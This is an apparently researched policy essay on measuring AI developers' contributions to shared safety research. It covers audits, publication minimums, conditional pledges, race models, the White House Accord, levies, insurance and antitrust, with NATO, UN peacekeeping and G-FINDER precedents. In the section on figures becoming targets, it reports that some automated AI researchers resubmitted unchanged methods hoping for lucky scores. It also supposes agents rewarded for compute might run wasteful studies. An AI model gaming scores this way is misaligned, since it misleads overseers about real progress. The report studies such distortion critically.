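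Averaging many reports would help only if the errors were accidental and independent. In that case, 26 fortnightly reports with errors of 6 points each would give a yearly average with an error of about 1.2 points. But a project in the wrong category is likely to stay there in later reports, and compute that the auditor does not know about is likely to remain unknown.

### Publishing the work instead of judging it

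Under AI Futures Project's proposed minimum for safety research, for example 25 percent of compute, a company would have to publish all the code and outputs from that compute, with limited exceptions. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check that it did, but they would not have to separate safety research from capability research. A company that used the 25 percent for capability research would have to give the results to its rivals, and outsiders could easily notice an egregious violation.

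Openness reduces the temptation to do capability research but may not remove it. Suppose a capability finding is worth 10 to a company that keeps it secret and 2 once every rival has it, while a safety finding is worth 1. Choosing the capability finding over the safety finding gains the company 9 if it can keep the result secret, but only 1 if it has to publish. It would still choose capability, and publishing would speed up every other developer too. AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure frontier capabilities and use the results to adjust the minimums, which could correct for some of this.

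The rule is useful for measuring contributions because it counts only compute whose results other developers can use. In the earlier example of three invented developers, only 6 of A's units of safety compute would count. If the minimum were 25 percent of R&D compute, A would have to provide 250 units of published work, about 42 times what it now provides. B would have to provide 100 and now provides 10, while C would have to provide 25 and now provides 20.

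Auditors would still need a full inventory of a company's chips to check whether a reported 25 percent of its compute was really 25 percent. They would also have to confirm that the published results came from the compute the company says it used, perhaps by rerunning a sample of the jobs. But comparing a rerun's result with the published one takes less judgement than deciding what a project is for.

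The rule would burden companies whose safety research depends on trade secrets. Tan (2026) suspects that AI companies have an "internal warehouse" of alignment research that is too close to their secret methods for post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour, to ever be published. AI Futures Project's example figures leave only 5 percent of compute for anything besides outside customers and open research. A company would have to publish its most sensitive alignment work or fit it into that 5 percent alongside its secret capability research.

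Monitoring creates a similar problem. A company could publish the code of a system that watches its agents, but the system's outputs would include records of internal work. In Dean and Larsen's example, misuse classifiers take 4 percent of compute. That would use most of the remaining 5 percent unless the government counted the classifiers as part of serving customers.

Some findings are also too dangerous to publish. For example, testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may produce usable instructions. The "limited exceptions" would presumably cover such work, but someone would have to judge each request. If the exceptions covered a fifth of the 25 percent, a company's unpublished compute could double from 5 to 10 percent of the total. The government could require companies to share the exempted work privately with auditors and other developers.

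Rivals' gains from published research are a problem mainly when the research also improves capability or when the rivals do not have to publish anything in return. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them. They can follow by training on the outputs of American models, adopting efficiency methods that American companies have already proved, or reading about promising techniques in blog posts. A published test for deception would probably help them little, but a published post-training method might help them more, so the research in Tan's warehouse is probably also what would help rivals most.

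If a Chinese developer adopts a method for detecting deception, its models become safer and the public benefits, wherever the method came from. But the rule would divide the burden of research unfairly. Two American developers covered by it would each receive the other's published research in return for their own, while a developer abroad would receive both without having to contribute any, unless its own government adopted the same minimum.

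## How a measure changes what developers do

Publishing figures on each developer's contribution could reduce free-riding, push developers towards whatever work the measure counts, or make no difference, depending on who responds to the figures and how. Even accurate figures would not stop free-riding, at home or abroad, unless somebody acted on them.

### Promises that depend on other promises

In the three-developer example, each developer gains by not funding research, whatever the others do. Conditional promises change that. Suppose A, B and C each sign the statement "I will fund one unit if both of the others do." If everyone signs and pays, A pays 1 and receives research worth 1.5. If A refuses to sign, B and C don't have to pay, so nobody funds anything and A ends with zero. A can no longer get its best outcome, in which only the others pay.

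That outcome returns if A can sign and then secretly keep its money. A would gain 1.0 instead of 0.5, so B and C need a figure they can check. The check can be quite weak if the agreement runs for many periods and ends for good when somebody catches a cheat. Let *q* be the chance that an audit catches a cheat in any one period, and let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next period compared with this one. An honest developer's gains add up to 0.5/(1 − δ), and a cheat's to 1/(1 − δ(1 − *q*)). Honesty pays when

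*q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the audit has to catch a cheat one time in nine. That rises to one time in three at 0.75 and every time at 0.5. A developer that expects one company to win the market within months gives later periods little weight, so audits have to be most reliable when the race is closest to its end. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which would end the agreement even though nobody had cheated.

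OpenAI's charter contains an older conditional promise that outsiders cannot check. The company promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the charter defines neither such a project nor what counts as close. The charter gives only a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and a rival could not tell when OpenAI considered it met.

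Agreements also need enough members. If only A and B fund a unit each, both receive 1.0 for a cost of 1 and gain nothing, so C can make the agreement worthless to them by staying out. When each unit is worth *b* to every developer, an agreement is worth joining only if it has more than 1/*b* members. With six developers and *b* = 0.3, four members are enough. Each gains 0.2, while the two developers outside gain 1.2 each without paying. Published figures would identify those two, but the four members would lose by cancelling the research to punish them.

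### Employees, customers and investors

Researchers, journalists and legislators may put pressure on a developer even if its rivals can't. Safety researchers are scarce, and some leave companies that they think neglect safety. Felstead cites Jan Leike's complaint, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI's 20 percent pledge also gave journalists and US senators a specific commitment to ask about, though there is no public evidence that their questions got its researchers more chips.

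According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that developers already have a strong reason to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. Like the other commercial reasons for safety work, this one is stronger for faults that customers notice than for a small chance of catastrophe.

Investors may soon see more of these figures. Clubic reports that Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially for stock-market listings in the summer of 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions a recommendation that the US Securities and Exchange Commission make companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, which would not cover safety compute. If companies did disclose their safety compute, investors who fear a ruinous accident might welcome a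 high share, while those who want growth might see it as computing power that earns no revenue.

### When the figure becomes the target

The more people reward a figure, the more reason a developer has to raise it by any means available. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Rewarding the measured tasks makes the worker do more of them, partly by taking effort away from the rest. The paper's best-known example is paying teachers by test scores, which may lead them to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

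Let *B*₁ be the value of a little more measured work and *B*₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work. Let *s* be the amount of unmeasured work that disappears for each extra unit of measured work. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best reward for a unit of measured work is

*B*₁ − *sB*₂

If both kinds of work are worth 1 and *s* is one half, the best reward is 0.5, half of what the measured work is worth. If the unmeasured work is worth 2 instead, the best reward is zero. When the measure is noisy, a worker who dislikes risk should get a smaller reward than these.

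Suppose a developer divides 10 units of effort between large experiments, which are measured, and a small team's proofs, which are not, and that the protection it gets is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. An even split gives 2√5, or about 4.5. If a reward for compute moves the split to 9 units of experiments and 1 of proofs, measured safety research rises by 80 percent, but protection falls to 4. The reward would have to raise total effort to about 13 units, with all of the increase going to experiments, to restore the original protection.

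Developers could distort a safety share in at least three ways, but there is little evidence for any of them. No developer appears to have had a contract, tax or legal duty that depended on its safety share, so nobody has observed how a company behaves under that pressure.

The easiest way for a developer to raise its measured contribution is to relabel projects. It could count a team that builds an automatic judge of code as safety instead of capability research without changing the team's work. The closest public case is OpenAI's later, broader description of its 20 percent pledge. The new description made the pledge easier to keep, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI relabeled any project. Anthropic counted mixed work as capability research in its own figures, but it had little to gain from a higher safety number.

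A company could also choose studies that use many chips but produce little knowledge, for example by repeating a familiar test on ever larger models. Nobody has publicly documented a developer doing this to raise its share. AI agents have shown similar behaviour on a small scale. Some of Anthropic's automated researchers resubmitted unchanged methods, hoping for a lucky score. If agents do most safety research and receive rewards for the compute they use, they might run more wasteful studies without any executive ordering them.

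Human-led work could suffer under a compute target because it uses few chip-hours. Companies already published little on some subjects, such as risks from AI systems interacting with each other, before anybody measured their safety compute, so a target can't have caused that shortage, though it might make it worse.

Holmström and Milgrom's paper also suggests, as a remedy, giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. Developers could meet a compute minimum with large experiments, while a pooled fund paid theorists fixed salaries.

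### Why developers race

A safety share could be accurate and undistorted without changing why developers take risks. In Gan's takeoff model, three racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they finish in 69 months with a risk of about 6 percent.

Racing developers have two reasons to go faster than the common rule. First, they are competing for commercial leadership. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together has a 55 percent chance of winning the market, instead of one third. Second, a catastrophe would destroy every developer's business, so each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds.

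Gan measures both with a hurdle, the smallest cut in total hazard for which a developer will accept one more month of delay. For racing developers it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profit, κ is the advantage from a month's head start, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three developers, *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule it is just *r*. Taking away one reason at a time gives the cases in between:

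| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Capability research, share of compute | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| No contest for leadership | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Full race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |

Removing the contest alone eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that separate the race from the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. But if developers already count all the danger they add, the contest explains only 39 percent of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every advantage of speed. Averaged over both orders of removing the causes, the contest explains 65 percent. When Gan starts instead from a 25 percent risk at full speed, that average falls to 44 percent, and the uncounted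 danger explains more of the gap than the contest does.

Neither reason depends on how much safety research the other developers can see. If one developer cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the same cut would achieve if every developer made it. A published figure might earn the restrained developer some praise, but the developer would still have given up most of its chance of leading the market.

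Publishing capability findings has a much larger effect in the model. If every developer released its findings at once, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. They would also share one frontier, so each would take into account the whole danger of advancing it. They would slow to the pace of the common rule. The worry that published methods speed up rivals holds for rivals that keep researching as hard as before, but in the model developers cut their research because it no longer gives them a lead.

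In practice, publication would fall short of this. Gan says that a delay before release gives the publisher a head start, that companies would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would also read the findings. A rule that covered only part of a company's capability research might therefore help rivals catch up while the race continued in private. Gan adds that monitoring safety compute, unlike publication, reveals no findings and so leaves the contest in place.

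The model can't show that the contest causes real companies to race. Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research and then set κ to produce that split, so the model shows how strong the contest would have to be. No value of κ produces the split if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. Each developer also picks one research share for the whole period and cannot respond when a rival cheats or pulls ahead. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each developer would gain by breaking it. The strongest reply is that this version of the model leaves out repeated promises with audits, like those of A, B and C.

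### The White House Accord

The main agreement among American developers so far doesn't use a common measure at all. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the four things each company agreed to do:

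- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix any problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes what they find

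The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees review compliance by then.

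None of the four steps requires a company to devote a set amount of compute, money or staff to safety. A company like the silent developer in the earlier example could complete all four without doing any research that others can use. The Accord therefore addresses the risk each company imposes but not the underfunding of shared research.

The signatories would also be hard to compare. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method. Gan adds that the companies don't have to publish the results, and argues that the Accord won't slow the race because each company can still choose its own pace. Gan's model does not cover how well the monitoring works, so the controls could prevent accidents that the model leaves out. Once a company has given an outside auditor access to its systems, it would also cost much less to have the same auditor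 check a compute figure later.

### Levies and insurance

Governments could make developers pay for shared research, without needing them to promise anything, by charging a levy on capability compute and putting the money into a public research fund. Developers A, B and C, with 1,000, 400 and 100 units of R&D compute, together use 1,380 units for purposes other than safety. A levy of 8.7 percent on those units would raise the equivalent of 120 units, which matches the three developers' combined safety compute. If each could deduct the safety work it publishes, A would pay 76, B would pay 21, and C would pay nothing because its published safety work exceeds its levy.

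A levy also gives developers less reason to relabel projects. If A falsely moves 100 units from capability to safety, it saves fewer than 9 units of levy. Under a minimum safety share, the same false label would let it avoid 100 units of real safety research. The deduction for published work restores some of the incentive to relabel, but A would have to publish the work to claim the deduction. The levy's weakness is that it raises money quickly while few researchers are available to supervise new projects. It also does little about the contest for leadership if every rival pays the same rate.

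Insurance could achieve a similar result through the companies' self-interest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, proposes a single specialised insurer for a few major developers to cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. The paper mentions cases in which insurers have paid for safety research and spread safer methods among their customers.

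A mutual insurer can have a reason to fund research even when no single developer does. Suppose that a unit of research costs 1 and cuts the expected claims of developers A, B and C by 0.5 each. A would lose 0.5 by paying for it alone, whereas the mutual, which pays all three developers' claims, would save 1.5 in claims. To set each member's premium, the mutual would also need to estimate the risk that member creates, and it would lose money if the estimate were too low.

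Insurance can make companies more careless because someone else pays for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Critics of regulation by insurance also cite insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information. The proposal would use a single mutual insurer to avoid price competition, and would bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. It concludes that such a mutual is unlikely to form unless the government requires the cover. Even then, premiums would reflect large accidents better than the very worst ones, because an insurer could not compensate anyone for human extinction and would face no claims from it.

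### What competition law allows

Companies that agree on quotas have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others under the rule of reason. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pact to slow development as a limit on output, and that safety reasons would probably not justify it. A court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research very differently if each company set its own development schedule.

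A minimum safety share falls between the two. It supports research, but the chips it reserves cannot serve customers or train a better product. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at its stated purpose. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues by contrast that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output.

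Companies would also face legal trouble if they agreed to treat a minimum as a maximum. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cutting emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required. If A, B and C agreed that 6 percent was enough, and B then dropped a plan to spend 10 percent, they would be doing much the same thing with safety.

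The U.S. National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust suits. Courts judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, and a company that loses may owe only actual damages instead of three times as much. Felstead notes that the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (2019) also excludes exchanges of information about costs, sales or profitability that the venture does not reasonably need. If rivals compared what each had lost by delaying a product, that exclusion could apply. An auditor could reduce this risk by collecting the figures and giving the companies only the totals.

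Conditional promises carry their own risk, because "I will if you will" reads like a contract offer. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google over the calls for a slowdown. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' responses as acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. In November, a federal judge refused to let SpaceX's AI division separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

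A law that set the quota would avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. Congress could also exempt them. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one such attempt in September. Enforcers seem unenthusiastic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern.

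The department can already review a proposed collaboration and say whether it would object. A shared research fund that takes a fixed contribution from each member and doesn't limit anyone's products would be a reasonable candidate for review. A favourable answer would not bind private plaintiffs or the courts, though Mondaq suggests that judges may find official guidance persuasive.

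## What happened when alliances and other groups measured shares

NATO, the military alliance of 32 countries in North America and Europe, has a shared fund with fixed contributions. Each member also pays for its own armed forces, which help to protect the others. NATO has compared its members' spending under a common definition since 1963, so its record shows what a measure of contribution can and can't do over decades. The United Nations and the funders of research on neglected diseases have had similar arguments about other kinds of contribution.

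### Why the largest member pays more

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) models how much defence a country buys when its allies' forces also protect it. Suppose a large country would buy 100 units on its own and a small one would buy 30. If they form an alliance and keep their forces, both have 130 units, more than either thinks worth the cost. The large country cuts its forces until the total is back to 100. The small country now gets far more than 30 units for free, so it buys none. In reality it would still buy some, because the savings make it richer and it spends part of them on defence.

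The model predicts that larger members spend a larger share of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this by ranking 14 NATO members by the size of their economies in 1964 and by the share of income they spent on defence. The shares ranged from 9.0 percent in the United States to 1.7 percent in Luxembourg. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49 for 1964 and 0.635 for 1960.

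Portugal was the largest exception, with the second-smallest economy of the 14 but the second-highest share, at 7.7 percent. Olson and Zeckhauser mention the forces it raised to suppress the independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO's purposes. Without Portugal, the 1964 correlation would be 0.73. Portugal got credit under a spending measure for pursuing its own aims, just as a developer would get credit under a safety share for human-feedback training it wanted for its product.

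The shared costs showed a different pattern. NATO members negotiated a fixed percentage that each would pay of any spending on common pipelines, depots and similar facilities. Among the 14 members in 1960, the shares were:

| | Share of income | Share of military budgets | Share of common facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |

The facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, which explains part of the difference. Olson and Zeckhauser put more weight on the fixed percentages. A country pays the whole price of a tank it buys for itself, but only a fraction of the price of each extra shared depot. The same rule would solve the problem of developers A, B and C, who each gain 0.5 from a unit of research that costs 1. If each pays a third of every unit, each comes out 0.17 ahead and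 all three want the research. But if C gained only 0.2, it would vote against paying a third, though the unit would still be worth 1.2 to the group, so each developer's share has to depend on how much it benefits.

According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), NATO's common funds came to about $5.2 billion in 2025, roughly 0.3 percent of its members' defence spending. The United States pays 14.9 percent of the common funds. AI developers' pooled funds are also tiny relative to their own budgets.

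Olson and Zeckhauser also pointed out that a country loses when an ally falls to the enemy, while a firm gains when a competitor goes bankrupt. A developer that lets a rival do the shared research saves money and leaves the rival with less to spend on its products. Sharing the burden should therefore be harder for AI companies than for allies, except where an accident at one company would hurt all of them.

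Within NATO, a country's size no longer predicts much about the share it spends on defence. The same calculation for 31 members, using NATO's (2025) estimates for 2024, gives a correlation below 0.1. Poland, Estonia and Latvia all spent a larger share than the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser had allowed for this, since a country on the enemy's border may value defence more than a distant one. Among AI developers, the companies that most fear a catastrophe might likewise do more than their size suggests. Only Anthropic's safety share has been published, so nobody can test whether size or fear of a catastrophe predicts a developer's share.

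### From 2 percent to 5 percent

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that members should spend 2 percent of GDP on defence. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO leaders meeting in Wales promised to "aim to move towards the 2% guideline within a decade", wording that The Japan Times (2023) called slippery. In 2023 they made 2 percent a minimum. In June 2025 they agreed in The Hague to spend 5 percent by 2035, with at least 3.5 percent for core defence and up to 1.5 percent for related spending, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. Members must submit annual plans, and Spain negotiated an exemption.

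The number of members that reached 2 percent changed little for eight years:

| Year | Members at 2% or more |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 |
| 2015 | 4 |
| 2016 | 4 |
| 2017 | 3 |
| 2018 | 5 |
| 2019 | 6 |
| 2020 | 8 |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2022 | 7 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 18 |
| 2025 | 28 |

The counts up to 2024 come from NATO's June 2025 tables, and the 2024 count allows for later corrections. Recent counts can fall as better data arrive. ICAEW's *Chart of the week* (2024) reported that NATO expected 23 members to reach the target in 2024, five more than the later tables show.

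The 2014 promise by itself seems to have done little. Latvia, Lithuania, Belgium and Spain all made it, and each spent between 0.88 and 0.97 percent of GDP that year. By 2021 Latvia and Lithuania, which border Russia, had reached 2.16 and 1.95 percent, while Belgium was at 1.04 and Spain at 1.02. The Moscow Times' *NATO Spending Failing to Match Rhetoric on Russia Threat* (2015) described a study by the European Leadership Network, a think tank, which found six months after the summit that only members near Russia were raising their budgets quickly.

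Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had a much larger effect. CSIS calculates that the European members and Canada increased their spending in real terms by 33 percent between 2014 and 2022, or about 3.6 percent a year, and by 54 percent between 2022 and 2025, or about 15.5 percent a year. Finland and Sweden joined NATO in 2023 and 2024, and their budgets account for about an eighth of the later increase. Without them, spending still grew by about 14 percent a year.

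American pressure probably explains some of the last jump. In NATO's estimates, Belgium's defence spending rose from 1.29 percent of GDP in 2024 to 2.00 percent in 2025, three years after the invasion but in the first year of President Trump's second term. Agence Europe's *Allies commit to spending 5% of their GDP on defence by 2035* (2025) reported that Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said members would never have agreed to 5 percent without Trump's pressure, though Rutte had reason to flatter Trump. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that moral appeals to small members would fail because low spending was in their national interest, but doubts about American protection change what is in a member's interest.

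The war and the pressure may have made governments spend more, but the target affected where they stopped. In the June 2025 estimates for that year, 16 of the 30 members with a figure were between 2.00 and 2.06 percent, and none was between 2.06 and 2.28.

A minimum safety share for AI developers could follow the same course, with companies changing little until a serious accident or a government's threat, then clustering just above the minimum. Developers could move faster than governments did, since a company can reassign chips in a day. But they have no clear counterpart to the United States, which could pressure its allies because it supplied most of their protection.

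### What counts as defence

NATO's definition of defence spending covers several cases that would also come up in measuring safety shares. Spending on police and coast guards counts only in proportion to the forces that have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad (NATO, 2026). A government can count the military part of a project that also has civilian uses only if it can account for that part separately. Spending on weapons research counts even if the research fails. Only the donor counts military aid from one member to another. Developers would need equivalent rules for research that improves both safety and capability, for failed experiments and for money they give to outside researchers.

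Governments still disagreed about the totals. NATO said in its annual report of March 2026 that all members had reported at least 2 percent for 2025. By July, revised figures put three members below that level. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, gives 1.86 percent for Czechia, 1.57 for Slovenia and 1.48 for Albania.

Czechia had reported 2.01 percent. The dispute has continued into the next year, for which the Czech government reports 2.06 percent and NATO estimates 1.78, according to Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO's 2% defense spending target* (2026). Rutte wrote to Slovenia's former prime minister that the country had counted projects outside the agreed definition, according to Република's *Руте* (2026). The Slovenian government accepts the 1.57 percent and promises a review in *Ministers in Brussels discuss defense investments, capabilities,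 Ukraine* (2026). A new government had taken office by then, which may have made the admission easier.

Czechia's original figure was about 9 percent too high by NATO's count, even though NATO had used a common definition for more than sixty years. Governments also publish budgets, which parliaments examine. AI companies have neither a shared definition of safety research nor public accounts of it, so their first figures could well contain larger errors.

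NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) projects that five members will reach 3.5 percent of GDP for core defence in 2026, while 17 will reach 1.5 percent for related spending, the looser of the two new categories. This does not prove that governments are relabelling other spending, because they may have paid for such things all along, but a broad category makes a target easier to reach. Italy plans to raise its combined spending to 2.8 percent of GDP in 2026, and most of the increase will come from domestic security such as police work, according to Reuters' *Analysis-NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026). A definition can also change for good reasons. The general rule excludes direct military aid to countries outside NATO, but the Friedrich Naumann Foundation notes that the agreement in The Hague lets members count their aid to Ukraine's defence.

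NATO does not fine members that miss a spending target, and its main penalty in 2026 was embarrassment. Murray (2026) reported in *Albania NATO summit hangs in balance as US slams security 'free riders'* that officials had left Albania's turn to host the 2027 summit out of a draft declaration to press it to spend more. After the 2026 summit, ICDS still described the 2027 meeting as planned for Albania. Officials could single out Albania because they had a spending figure for each country and the authority to reject the one Albania supplied. An auditor of AI developers would also need a figure for each developer and the authority to reject the figures developers supply.

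### Measuring more than money

Lawrence (2024), in *Burden Sharing*, objects that the 2 percent guideline measures what members put in, not what they get for it, and that it measures relative spending instead of real amounts. NATO's June 2025 estimates show how much the second point matters for six members:

| Member | Spending in 2025 (billions of dollars, 2021 prices) | Share of GDP | Real growth since 2014 |
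|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 845 | 3.22% | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 81 | 2.40% | 30% |
| France | 64 | 2.05% | 28% |
| Poland | 35 | 4.48% | 255% |
| Lithuania | 2.9 | 4.00% | 535% |
| Estonia | 1.2 | 3.38% | 116% |

The United States ranks first in NATO by amount of defense spending, fourth by share of GDP and last by growth. France spends more than 50 times as much as Estonia but a much smaller share of its GDP. A single year can also mislead. Bulgaria's share rose from 1.45 percent in 2018 to 3.14 percent in 2019, which made it look like one of NATO's most generous members, then fell to 1.59 percent in 2020. Anthropic's data from a single week in July has the same weakness.

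Because pensions count as defence spending, a NATO government could reach 2 percent without buying any new vehicles. Members therefore also promised in 2014 to spend at least 20 percent of their defence budgets on major equipment and related research. CSIS finds that the average equipment share rose from 13 percent in 2014 to nearly 32 percent in 2025. AI Futures Project's proposed minimum for safety research would similarly require companies to publish the work.

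None of these figures measures what a member does on joint missions. Greece was one of the three members that spent more than 2 percent of GDP in 2014, but it sent only a small contingent to the war in Afghanistan. Denmark spent 1.15 percent that year but lost more than 40 soldiers in the war, about as many per head of population as the United States. Judged by casualties, Denmark was among the most generous members, though its share of GDP made it look like a free-rider. Casualties are a poor measure on their own, since a badly led army may lose more soldiers and achieve less. Counting developers' costs has a similar problem, since a wasteful developer may spend more and achieve less.

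In *Burdensharing and Its Discontents*, Mallory, Germanovich and colleagues (2024) at RAND, an American research organisation, built an index of what each ally could bring to a war, counting personnel, aircraft and artillery as well as spending. Stars and Stripes (2024) quotes their argument that the Pentagon cannot tell from spending alone how money becomes military capability, or how well each ally can use it.

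RAND estimates that the United States carries about 47 percent of the total burden on this index, and calls the division less lopsided than it might seem. The United States accounted for 67 percent of NATO's defence spending in 2023. The change of measure explains only part of the gap, because RAND's study also covers allies in Asia.

The index still involves judgement. Mallory and colleagues recommend updating it every two years and surveying opinions on how well each ally's forces would fight. Experts would similarly have to judge whether an AI safety method works. CSIS's *Pulling Their Weight*, which also tried to look beyond money, left measures such as shared operational risk for later because the data were not yet available. An index of AI developers would be harder to compile, because outsiders can count another country's aircraft but not the safeguards inside a company.

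### Who pays for peacekeeping and who sends soldiers

The United Nations charges every member a share of its peacekeeping budget and assigns most of it to rich countries. Poorer countries supply most of the soldiers, with Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Rwanda among the largest contributors. A country's rank therefore depends on whether money or troops are counted, and the United States would rank near the top by money but near the bottom by troops.

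Here too, the money a country pays is not the same as the cost it bears. The UN pays governments a flat sum for each soldier they send, recently about $1,400 a month. A government that spent $600 a month on a soldier's pay and upkeep would gain $800, while one that spent $6,000 would lose $4,600. The first country's soldiers still face the danger, though its government may also value the training and prestige. Rich countries get a less violent world without risking many of their own soldiers. When members pay their assessments late, the UN often reimburses the troops' governments late, so poor countries in effect lend money to rich ones.

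Setting each member's share by formula does not guarantee that members will pay it. Olson and Zeckhauser compared what 97 UN members paid in 1961 with what the organisation had asked of them, and found that larger economies tended to pay more of their quotas (a correlation of 0.40). This pattern held even though members that fell short risked losing prestige and membership rights.

The division between payers and providers could suit AI safety. A large developer could pay a fixed contribution into a fund, while universities and small companies with cheaper researchers did the work. The providers might even gain financially, and the arrangement would be a good bargain for both sides if the research is useful. It would not work for research that requires access to the largest models, because only the developers can provide that. It is also easier for a company to hide how much of its best people's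 time it gives than for a government to hide whether it has sent a battalion.

### Counting research on neglected diseases

G-FINDER, a survey by the research group Policy Cures Research, tracks worldwide spending to develop new drugs, vaccines, diagnostics and similar products for diseases that mainly affect poor countries. It is the closest existing precedent for measuring AI developers because it measures contributions to shared research, whereas peacekeeping and defence are services.

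Its definition of eligible research is unusually strict. According to Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease R&D Scope* (2023), a disease must meet three conditions:

- it disproportionately affects people in low- and middle-income countries
- it needs new or better products
- the market is too small for private companies to invest enough in those products by themselves

The third condition excludes research that pays for itself. Applied to AI, it would probably remove most work on human feedback and keep work on rare but catastrophic failures. Someone would have to decide which kinds of research to count, but G-FINDER does this for diseases with an expert committee and publishes the result.

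Policy Cures Research's *G-FINDER 2024* (2025) also excludes valuable work that is not product research, including the delivery of health programmes, advocacy, routine disease surveillance and general training. A government that treats millions of malaria patients gets no credit for doing so. The silent developer would be in the same position, which is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the survey for a measure of everything a contributor does.

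Money that passes through several organisations can be counted more than once. If a government gives $10 million to a foundation, which gives it to a university, and all three report it as research funding, adding up their reports would give $30 million. G-FINDER collects records of individual grants, which allow analysts to match what one organisation paid with what another received. Its designers also had to decide how to treat grants that cover several years, overheads, different financial years and general funding that helps research on several diseases at once. Contributions from AI developers could be double counted too. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, for example, could appear both in its own total and in that of the UK institute that runs the fund.

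Pharmaceutical companies do not make grants to themselves, so they report their own spending as the number of staff on each programme, their salaries and the direct costs of projects. They leave out softer items such as donated goods and the cost of capital. This is close to the total-cost measure that treated the training team and the proof team as similar contributors. A version for safety research would add compute at an agreed price.

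As with NATO, the result depends on the denominator. According to an early edition of the survey, described in Devex's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns*, the United States supplied 73 percent of all public funding, or $1.5 billion. That was 15 times as much as the United Kingdom gave, but a little more than twice as much relative to national income.

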